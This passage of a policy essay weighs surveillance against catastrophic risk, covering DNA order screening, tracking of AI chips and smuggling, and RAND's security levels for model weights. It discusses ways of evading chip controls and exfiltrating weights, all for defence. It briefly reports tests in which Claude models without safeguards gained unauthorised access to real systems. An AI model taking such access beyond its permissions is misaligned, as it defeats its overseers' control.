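If a lasting tyranny were as bad as devastation, universal monitoring would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of devastation by more than it increased the chance of tyranny. If it raised the chance of tyranny from Caplan's 5% to 15%, for example, it would have to reduce the chance of devastation by more than 10 percentage points. Nobody knows either number. Caplan argues from history that few problems were as intolerable as they seemed at the time, and that many were better than the attempted cure. He worries that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for a world government. This argument is persuasive while the black ball is hypothetical, but it would convince few people once cities were being destroyed.

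Bostrom replies that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one built in a panic. Such a system could require several independent bodies to agree before anyone used it, and could give each official only the information needed for a particular decision. The rush to expand surveillance after September 2001 supports his expectation of panic. But the German search for sleepers drew on nuclear workers' vetting records, so files collected under a careful system may later be used less carefully.

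### Watching the watchers

In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the science-fiction writer David Brin argues that the real danger is that too few people will have surveillance technology. If governments are going to watch citizens anyway, he wants citizens to watch their governments just as closely. According to a review on Econlib, Brin thinks liberty depends on the state being accountable, not on its being weak.

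Bruce Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, objects that the idea of a transparent society ignores the value of privacy in itself. He also argues that it leaves a difference in power, because a citizen who learns a police officer's secrets still can't arrest him. In *Privacy and Power* (2008), Schneier favours training cameras on the police and putting them in offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists, but he thinks monitoring everyone without a warrant produces control rather than liberty.

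Brin answered in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that markets, science and democracy all work better when the people in them know more. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Snooping vs. privacy*, he rejected the charge that it is utopian to expect ordinary people to watch those in power, saying this has already worked by setting elites against each other. He also proposed that the inspectors who oversee American government agencies answer to an independent chief inspector instead of staying close to the agencies.

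That is a sensible reform for an ordinary police force, but it fits Bostrom's case badly, because anyone who watched footage of someone making an easy weapon would learn how to make one. Bostrom mentions a version of the panopticon in which the software sends anonymised clips to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities receive the full feed only if at least ten think it deserves investigation. This would restrain the officers, but it would also show each suspected recipe to 100 strangers. If weapons were easier to make, the public could safely learn less about what the officers were doing.

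### Making attacks less harmful

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for focusing on defence by speeding up technologies that protect people without concentrating power, including cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and better vaccines.

Defence of this kind works even if no one identifies the attacker. If each person with a new disease would otherwise infect three others, and filters, masks and vaccines together cut transmission by 70%, each would infect 0.9 on average and the outbreak would die out. The same measures help against natural epidemics, so the money spent on them isn't wasted if no attack comes.

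Bostrom also wants protective technologies to arrive before the dangerous ones, but he points out that this does not solve the problem where destruction has a lasting advantage over defence. Air filters, for example, would not protect a city from his glass-and-battery bomb. Buterin's approach is therefore strongest against disease, which also seems the most likely source of a weapon that is easy to make.

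### Checking orders for DNA

Biology still has a bottleneck that the easy bomb lacks, because a laboratory that needs a long stretch of DNA usually orders it from a specialist company. It can now also buy a benchtop machine and make the DNA itself. Bostrom suggested leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. Checks by suppliers provide some of the control over DNA that scarcity provides over plutonium.

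Jason Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* (2026) describes how his company and others screen DNA orders. They compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If part of it matches, they look into the customer, the institution and the purpose before deciding whether to make the DNA. Members of an industry consortium follow a common procedure, but only voluntarily, and a company that skips the checks may win the order.

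The checks have failed in tests. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported in 2024 that most of the suppliers they tried had filled orders that good screening should have stopped. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in the journal *Science* that screening software had missed some versions of dangerous proteins redesigned with AI. Software updates closed most of the gap. The underlying problem is that a sequence can be dangerous without resembling anything on a list. American guidance was due to switch from judging sequences by resemblance to judging them by function on 13 October 2026, but Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised instructions had not appeared eleven days before that date.

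On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced that guidance with a stricter policy, due to take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software. Apart from limited offline use, new benchtop machines may run only jobs that approved software has authorised.

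Privately funded laboratories and individuals are exempt, and a later president can change the policy. Congress could pass a law covering the whole market. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 that would make the Commerce Department require screening by all suppliers. NTI, a security research and campaign group, was still urging Congress in mid-November to merge it with a similar House bill and pass the result. Britain, the EU and New Zealand are working on their own rules. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks American rules may spread anyway, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

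DNA screening restricts liberty far less than the panopticon would. A customer gives up some confidentiality about unpublished research, and the FBI may learn of a flagged order, but people who never buy DNA are unaffected. The checks aren't intrusive in the way the questions at Cimarron were. But the penalties could lead universities to watch their staff more closely, because one researcher's violation can count against the whole university.

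The scientists quoted by 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, welcome the new US rules on synthetic DNA but don't expect them to stop everyone. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the rules will make misuse harder, though he finds some key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that they don't cover benchtop machines already in use, or every other way to modify a pathogen. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whether an epidemic was natural or deliberate.

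## Can AI chips be tracked as nuclear material is?

Screening DNA orders works as well as it does because most laboratories buy from a few suppliers. The supply of AI chips is even more concentrated. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all of those. American politicians have therefore proposed tracking chips after they leave the factory, much as the IAEA tracks plutonium.

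### Countable, but everywhere

Unlike plutonium powder, chips can be counted exactly, and nobody can divert a small fraction of each one. Every chip can carry a serial number, and the newest ones also hold a cryptographic certificate that identifies them. The equivalent of material unaccounted for (MUF) should therefore be zero. If the records don't match the count, someone has made a clerical mistake, lied, or put chips in an undeclared location. More accurate measurement, which a plutonium plant badly needs, wouldn't resolve the discrepancy.

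Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. A company training a big model might use 3,200 of them. That takes 400 eight-chip servers, which weigh about 130 kilograms each, or more than 50 tonnes in total. With cooling, they draw about 4.5 megawatts, enough for a small town. By contrast, the plutonium for a bomb fits in a rucksack and needs no electricity. Chips also go out of date within several years, so a register of them doesn't need to last for millennia, as Spaemann thought the memory of nuclear waste must.

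Most of the other differences make tracking harder. Unexplained possession of plutonium is suspicious, but finding an AI chip proves very little, because universities, banks, film studios and weather services all use AI chips for harmless purposes, and owners sell them second-hand when better ones come out. A thief who returns plutonium can no longer make a bomb from it, whereas someone who trains a model on 3,200 borrowed chips for three months still has the model after returning them.

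The number of chips needed to build a given dangerous AI system also keeps falling, because programmers find more efficient methods and engineers make faster chips. By contrast, the IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kilograms, depends on physics, so there is no reason for it to shrink.

### How many chips have gone missing?

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China to keep its lead in AI, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Smugglers evade the ban, but nobody knows on what scale. Nvidia knows what it sold but not where all those chips are now, so every estimate of smuggling is indirect.

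Known cases give a minimum estimate of chip smuggling. The office of Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Together that is more than $800 million, or about 27,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. This total leaves out undetected networks and may be far too low. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the US has charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars.

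In July 2025 the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months. Contracts show prices and quantities, but they don't prove that the chips were delivered.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing in 2025 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. These figures include undetected smuggling. Even the low figure is enough for three simultaneous training runs of 3,200 chips each, and the median is enough for more than 40. The IAEA worries about a 1% error at a reprocessing plant, while the highest plausible figure for smuggled chips is more than ten times the lowest.

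Legal sales could matter more than any of this. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, about six times the median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. The approvals covered Nvidia's H200, which is two generations behind the company's best, and chips from AMD. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Even a perfect register would not block such sales, because the government itself approved the buyers.

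### Where is the chip?

The simplest tool is a register of owners, like the one most countries keep for cars. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would allow one for exported chips. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version of the bill offered in June, would let the Commerce Department record the location and current user of every exported data-centre chip. The department could demand this information from anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards or distributes the chips.

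Such a register shows how many chips each company has. This information would be valuable to competitors, but it reveals almost nothing about individuals as long as the owners are companies. The register's weakness is that it relies on honest reporting every time a chip changes hands. A smuggler could set up a company in Malaysia, buy 400 servers, report that they are running near Kuala Lumpur and ship them to China.

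A location check could expose that lie. A computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply takes $t$ seconds, the chip's distance $d$ in kilometres is at most

$$d \le \frac{200{,}000 \times t}{2}$$

A reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is within 100 kilometres of the landmark. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal go faster. A chip in Shanghai would need at least 37 thousandths of a second to answer a landmark in Kuala Lumpur, so it couldn't appear to be there unless the smuggler had copied its secret key.

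Real networks also add delays. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from most of China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait. The method also doesn't reveal which building a chip is in or who is using it.

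Nvidia already sells chips with software that can do part of this tracking. The program, Fleet Intelligence, infers a chip's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States to use the program. It has given no starting date. The program monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

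Customers install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software on their own servers. Nvidia says the software reports power use, temperature, workload and errors, and that a daily check confirms each chip's identity with a digital signature made on the chip. The identity check works only on the two newest generations of chips, which excludes large numbers of older ones, including the H100 and H200.

Smugglers can also choose not to run the program. A chip that stops reporting may be in Shenzhen, or it may be broken or switched off. If 2% of 100,000 chips stopped reporting each year for innocent reasons, someone who diverted 120 could hide them among 2,000 others. Huizenga's version would let the Commerce Department require a report whenever a check fails, once the owner has had reasonable time to fix the fault. Nvidia could also make it harder to pass off diverted chips as broken by replacing broken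 chips only when customers return them.

Tracking chips eventually requires physical inspection, which Nvidia does at some customers' sites after delivery. The audits in the Chip Security Act are only "periodic", and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that a company with enough warning can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. She claims no legal expertise, but she is right that nuclear inspectors work differently, since they can make some visits unannounced. It would also help if inspectors picked serial numbers from the register and asked to see those chips, because a smuggler could otherwise fill the racks with borrowed ones.

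An inspector in a data centre sees racks, serial numbers and perhaps customers' names but, like an IAEA inspector, learns very little about the staff. The people who come under suspicion are mostly traders and company directors. A second bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would encourage their staff to report them. Someone whose information led to a fine would receive 10–30% of it, and their employer could not lawfully sack them for coming forward. At American nuclear plants, by contrast, workers have to report each other to their employer.

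### Who is using it?

A chip can stay at its registered location while a customer in another country uses it remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, previously advised that export rules didn't cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this earlier guidance.

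BIS (2026) then issued a rule, effective 19 November, to stop companies from getting round the export ban through data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of compute to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's calculation that this equals the full computing power of about 750 H100s.

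The rule relies on know-your-customer checks. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

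A Chinese student who rents four chips for a thesis is far below the threshold, and the rule doesn't require anyone to inspect what customers are computing. But it also covers customers who train or provide models on behalf of Chinese companies, so a data centre may have to ask a large customer who the work is for.

The threshold also gives customers a reason to split their orders. A company that wants 760 chips could set up 20 shell companies that rent 38 each. To detect this, the data centre would have to investigate customers well below the threshold, or compare customers' payment details and directors. The rule adds up capacity across "linked" data centres, so splitting an order between sites is less useful if the customer wants to train one model on all the chips together.

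Honest customers also bear some of the burden. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with an office in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now face more paperwork. He supports weeding out smugglers but worries about "vilifying an entire region".

Governments can also ask AI developers to report large training runs. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a US reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. These reports name the company and the model but don't identify the model's users. A developer could easily leave out a training run, but a register of chips would help regulators notice.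 For example, they could question a company that has 50,000 chips but reports no large runs.

### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. Congressional leaders had agreed to include it and two other bills in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

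The Chip Security Act has become less strict since its introduction. The text that the US Congress published in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on the chips. Huizenga's later version gave the department a year and let it accept audits or written assurances from a trusted company instead. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could do the tracking, as he recounts in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this, but less than three weeks later it announced that it would require some customers to use its own tracking software.

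The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and similarly powerful chips to China for at least 18 months, and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. The Match Act deals with chipmaking machines. A law on remote access would also settle doubts about BIS's authority for the November rule. BIS had earlier lobbied for new legislation, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority to regulate rented compute. Nvidia has also asked Congress to give BIS that authority.

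### From 3,200 chips to 15

A threshold has to be a number, and the right number keeps changing. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of an H100's theoretical maximum. In 90 days it does

$$4 \times 10^{14} \times 90 \times 86{,}400 \approx 3.1 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP.}$$

A training run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, therefore takes about 3,200 chips. If training methods become more efficient each year, the same capability will need less and less compute. The table shows how many of these chips a 90-day run would need.

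| Years later | If the compute needed falls threefold a year | If it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 1 | 1,070 | 540 |
| 2 | 360 | 90 |
| 3 | 120 | 15 |

Both rates are disputed estimates. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold improvement each year. Their range of 5 to 14 months implies a yearly improvement of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of this gain appears only in very large training runs and that small models have improved far more slowly. If so, the last row is much too pessimistic, because someone with 15 chips wouldn't benefit from most of the progress. But the table also leaves out improvements in the chips themselves, which would reduce the numbers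 further.

The fewer chips are missing, the harder it is to detect the loss. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 registered chips and inspectors want a 90% chance of noticing that some are missing. They need to look for fewer than ten serial numbers if 3,200 chips are gone, about 190 if 120 are gone, and about 1,420 if 15 are gone. Daily electronic checks could cover all 10,000, but only for chips that support them and are switched on.

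Electricity use also stops being a useful clue when a cluster is small. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister has announced that data centres there will have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use. Inspectors could then look for sites that use more power than their declared chips need, which could reveal an undeclared cluster that draws 4.5 megawatts. But fifteen chips draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as a few electric cars charging at home. To find those, the authorities would have to search the electricity records of small businesses and households. US police have looked for cannabis growers by the heat of their lamps, and in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) the Supreme Court held that scanning a home for heat was a search that required a warrant.

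The November rule on remote access has the same problem, because its threshold is a fixed amount of hardware. At the speed assumed here, 750 chips would take about 13 months to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP. After three years of threefold annual progress, they could produce an equally capable model in about two weeks, and a Chinese customer could still rent them without triggering the licence requirement.

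### Leaving small users alone

A government can leave its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and keep monitoring a limited number of rich companies. More companies will cross the threshold as compute gets cheaper, but it will no longer cover the capability that originally worried the government. Alternatively, the government can lower the threshold to keep up. After three years of threefold annual progress, the threshold would be about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which 120 chips can reach in 90 days. Princeton University bought 300 H100s for its researchers in 2024. The government would then be asking professors and start-ups to report their experiments, and cloud companies to investigate customers who spend less on compute than on rent.

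The best argument for a high threshold is that new capabilities usually appear first in the largest training runs, so a government that watches a few companies gets some warning before everyone else catches up. At the threefold rate, a capability that takes 3,200 chips today will take 15 in about five years, and at the sixfold rate in about three. Hospitals, software companies and vaccine makers could use that time to prepare. A high threshold also exempts the great majority of users, who will never do anything dangerous, and so avoids the many false alarms that come from screening a large population.

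American lawmakers seem to accept this reasoning. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act had two thresholds of chip power when a House committee approved it in January 2026, one for requiring a licence and a higher one for banning sales to countries of concern. Its sponsor, Representative Brian Mast, said that if the chips were only for war games on an Xbox, Nvidia could sell as many as it wanted to anybody. Huizenga's version of the Chip Security Act exempts chips that aren't designed or marketed for AI data centres, as well as any chip inside the United States.

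The risk of exempting small users depends on what 15 chips can do. If they can only produce a better chatbot, the risk is very small. If they can produce something that helps one person kill millions, that is Bostrom's problem, and neither threshold solves it. A fixed threshold would miss that person, and a falling one would require near-universal monitoring. A government that expects this should put most of its effort into the other bottlenecks, such as DNA suppliers, and into protecting people against attacks. Counting training compute would also miss someone who steals a finished model, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

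### Privacy

A server in a data centre doesn't follow its owner around as a phone does, so knowing which country it is in doesn't intrude on anyone's private life. The stronger objection is to the other data that tracking software sends with the location. Nvidia could use power and workload readings to tell when a customer starts a big project and how hard its machines are working, which is valuable information if the customer also buys from a rival. Records made for one purpose also tend to be used for others. When Nvidia announced the program in December 2025, it described the program as "opt-in" and "optional". Within a year, the company had decided to make it compulsory for a whole class of customers, for a purpose the announcement didn't mention.

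Nvidia says the program collects only data about machines, and it has published the code of the part that customers install so they can check this. A stricter response would be to collect less data, since an export officer needs to know that a chip is not in a forbidden country but does not need to know its temperature. Huizenga's version directs the Commerce Department to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks, but only when it develops later, enhanced requirements.

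Customer checks raise a different worry because they record the names of people and companies. A human-rights group that rents chips to analyse leaked documents may not want its identity in a file that a government can demand. Checking only large customers would protect the group if it rents 20 chips, but not if it rents 1,000.

### Remote shut-off

China's government has objected that American chips might contain hidden controls. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors" in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and repeated in its December announcement that they have no tracking hardware or kill switches.

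The complaint suited the Chinese government, which wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but the concern behind it is reasonable. If Washington could switch off chips abroad, it could threaten any country whose hospitals and banks ran on them. A criminal who discovered how the switch worked could do the same. Data centre operators in Germany have as much reason to object to these risks as those in China.

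Tracking doesn't require a kill switch, however. Fleet Intelligence can show Nvidia that a chip is in a forbidden region but can't disable the chip, according to TechSpot. Huizenga's version states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require kill switches or "geofencing", which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. It doesn't forbid the department to ask for them, either. Without a switch, tracking works like IAEA safeguards, which can reveal a violation but can't stop it. The US government can then prosecute the seller or cut off further supplies. On 23 November 2026, for example, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer suspected of diverting chips to China, on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies named on it.

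This restraint may not last. Foster plans to introduce a bill that would require licences to operate advanced chips, with a check before a chip could connect. This would in effect be a kill switch, since whoever issues the licences could stop issuing them. If Congress passed such a law, it would matter a great deal how long a licence lasted and whether one official could refuse to renew it.

### Concentrated power

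Nuclear inspectors work for an international agency, under agreements that governments have signed. The American government alone would hold the chip register, and it is also a competitor. Huizenga's version would require the Commerce Department to recommend measures that ensure "the technology leadership of the United States". A Malaysian company may reasonably wonder whether officials reading its data are looking for smugglers or for ways to help its American rivals.

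Some of the rules favour American companies. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. They still have to report the exempt shipments. Nvidia's tracking requirement also applies only to neoclouds from outside the United States. Waldron's complaint about the image of balance applies here, because foreign companies give up some confidentiality for American security.

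Nvidia would also gain power, because it would collect location data on customers it could punish by delivering late. And since those customers provide its income, it would have a reason to ignore violations. The British nuclear constables had a similar conflict of interest until Parliament gave them a separate police authority, and chip tracking could have a separate body too. Nvidia could run the landmarks and report only failed checks, while an independent auditor kept the register.

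Defenders of tracking can also argue that the lack of it concentrates power. If governments don't know who has the chips, a few companies can build the most capable AI systems without anyone outside being able to check on them. Tracking with a high threshold would apply to exactly those companies. This is a good answer to the claim that tracking always helps the strong. But it justifies registering the chips that large American companies hold at home at least as much as those of a neocloud in Johor, and the Chip Security Act doesn't cover chips in the United States.

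An international register of chips would be fairer than one kept in Washington, and China would be more likely to accept it. It would have to include the chips China makes itself, which American law cannot regulate. Neither the United States nor China has much incentive to show the other how many chips it has and what it uses them for, unless inspectors can confirm, without learning either country's secrets, that both are keeping an agreement.

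## Can model weights be guarded without monitoring staff and users?

A register of chips does little against someone who steals a finished model, because the thief can run it on a few rented chips. The developer therefore has to keep the model weights secret, even though many of its staff need to work with them.

### A theft that leaves nothing missing

A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so the equivalent of material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero whether or not the weights were stolen. Better measurement wouldn't reveal a theft, because the accounts are already correct.

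Copying is also fast. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. A line that carries a gigabit per second needs

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{10^{9}} = 8{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 2.2 \text{ hours.}$$

A thief may not need the whole file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, notes that versions with half a byte per weight still work fairly well, and that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Together, these reductions would cut the time needed for the theft to about 17 minutes. Nobody can take back a stolen copy. RAND counts at least one leading model that leaked irreversibly, and arguably two, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

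Because the file is large, a defender can also slow a theft by limiting how much data leaves the building. RAND suggests, for example, that approved researchers could each take out a gigabyte a month. A lone thief would then need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to remove a terabyte. But RAND's example allows 50 accounts, and an attacker who controlled all of them could take the whole terabyte in 20 months and a tenth of it in two. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief may need only a tenth of the file or less.

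Such limits are hardest to apply where the model serves customers, because its answers also count as outgoing data. At its second-highest level of security, RAND proposes letting out data equal to perhaps 5% of the weights' size each year, across all of a protected installation's connections. For a terabyte of weights, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or roughly 400 tokens (300 words) a second at about four bytes per token. A popular service would need a great many installations or a looser limit. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits, which some thought incredibly useful and others thought ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

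For staff, an output limit is like the radiation detector at the door of a plutonium plant, because both react only to what is leaving.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and described five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | New records about staff | New records about users |
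|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Which account opened the weights, and when | None |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | A permanent log of all sensitive actions; who falls for fake phishing emails | None |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Background checks on everyone; extensive screening every six months for people with access; colleagues' reports | Suspicious questions; unusual patterns across all of a user's sessions |
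| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Integrity tests; some monitoring of people with direct access; every entry to the protected area | Answers that look like the result of an attack |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Who was with whom, since nobody may work on the system alone | None |

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, proposes a first set of requirements for it.

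The strictest monitoring could affect very few people. At SL3, no more than 50 may work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and no more than 20 may make copies. In a company of 4,000, 50 people would be just over 1% of the staff. At SL4, the people with access would come under a scheme like the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US government uses for people who handle nuclear weapons. Some of RAND's experts wanted the number of people with access cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

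Several of RAND's other measures don't depend on judging anyone's character. Researchers can send questions to the model through software that never shows them the weights. A lab can require two people to approve any change to sensitive code. The security team can also leave a fake copy of the weights where no honest employee has reason to look and wait for someone to open it, though many experts think such traps don't work.

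These measures hinder some research. RAND concedes that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally needs full access to the weights. Some of this work is safety research, so a company that locks the weights away completely may find it harder to learn whether its model is dangerous.

RAND supports encouraging staff to report each other, citing a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because it doesn't show how many honest employees also behaved oddly, and in more than 60% of the cases nobody is recorded as having noticed anything.

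### What the companies say they do

Anthropic introduced stricter protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. It describes more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at non-state attackers. Two people must authorise access to the weights, staff computers run only approved software, and the network limits outgoing data. Anthropic acknowledged that the data limits were preliminary and that it still had to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

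OpenAI has also tightened its security, according to a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays that the company vets staff more thoroughly and controls sensitive information more strictly. The Decoder adds that OpenAI uses biometric checks at doors, keeps internal systems offline unless someone approves a connection, and limits employees to projects they are cleared for. How much the vetting intrudes on civil liberties depends on what it covers. Confirming an applicant's identity is much less intrusive than asking the questions Kerr-McGee put to its workers at Cimarron.

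The AI laboratory Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels in its Frontier Safety Framework. The 2025 version recommends controls at about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. It also says that these controls protect society much less if other developers don't adopt them.

All of this information comes from the companies themselves or from leaks, and outsiders can't easily check it. But it suggests that the leading companies aim for roughly SL2 or SL3, where most of the monitoring covers accounts, devices and data.

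Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models, running without their usual cyber safeguards, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In response, the company gave fewer people and programs standing access to weights and customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and monitored more of its infrastructure, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. Recording everything a program does doesn't infringe anyone's civil liberties, except that the records will also contain the instructions staff gave it. If AI systems do more of the sensitive work, companies may be able to tighten security considerably without learning more about their employees.

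### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Developers also want to protect their algorithmic insights, the methods that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's five security levels to these insights. An insight may be a few lines of code or an idea an engineer can explain in conversation, so limiting outgoing data does little to protect it, and the company has to control what people say and to whom.

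The lower levels are mild. At the second level, staff get security training and share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. At the third, software learns how each employee normally uses the company's systems and reports deviations, and the security team randomly checks desks and devices.

At the fourth level, the security team combines records of when people enter the building, where they travel, whom they meet and what they write to each other. Staff with access to the most sensitive insights must disclose every relationship that could expose them to pressure. The company reviews their publications, may search them when they leave, and lets them work remotely only from approved offices. At the fifth level, it might require them to live on or next to the site.

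This is intrusive in the sense used here because it extends to friendships and private life. It also affects many more people than guarding weights does, because a company can keep a file away from nearly everyone, but the researchers who improve its models have to know how the models work.

However, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't claim that every company needs the higher levels. They write that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level four and its insights only at level two. This combination is good for civil liberties because the close monitoring then falls on the few people who handle the weights. It also makes some sense for security. A thief with the weights can use the model at once, while a thief with only the method still needs data, months of work and thousands of chips, which a chip register might reveal.

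### Leaks and whistleblowers

One of the fourth-level measures is the canary trap, in which the company gives employees slightly different versions of a document so that a leaked copy shows whose it was. The trap identifies an engineer who sells a training method to a rival, but it works just as well to identify one who sends a regulator evidence that the company has ignored a danger.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want companies to protect people who report security concerns, starting at the second level. The fourth level also includes a security team that reads communications and reviews what staff tell the media. An employee would have trouble complaining privately about that team or the executives it reports to. RAND partly provides for this at SL4, where staff get instructions for taking suspicions of illegitimate access outside the company, for example to the FBI if a senior official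 is involved. Those instructions would not cover a dangerous model that the company released legitimately.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, says he had sent board members a memo criticising the company's security. He says a company lawyer later asked him what he thought about AI and the government's role in it, and whether he was loyal to the company. OpenAI said his concerns did not lead to his dismissal. He says the stated reason was a leak, which he describes as sharing a harmless planning document with outside researchers. An outsider can't tell which account is right, but if he remembers the questions correctly, an inquiry into a leak became an inquiry into his opinions, as at Cimarron.

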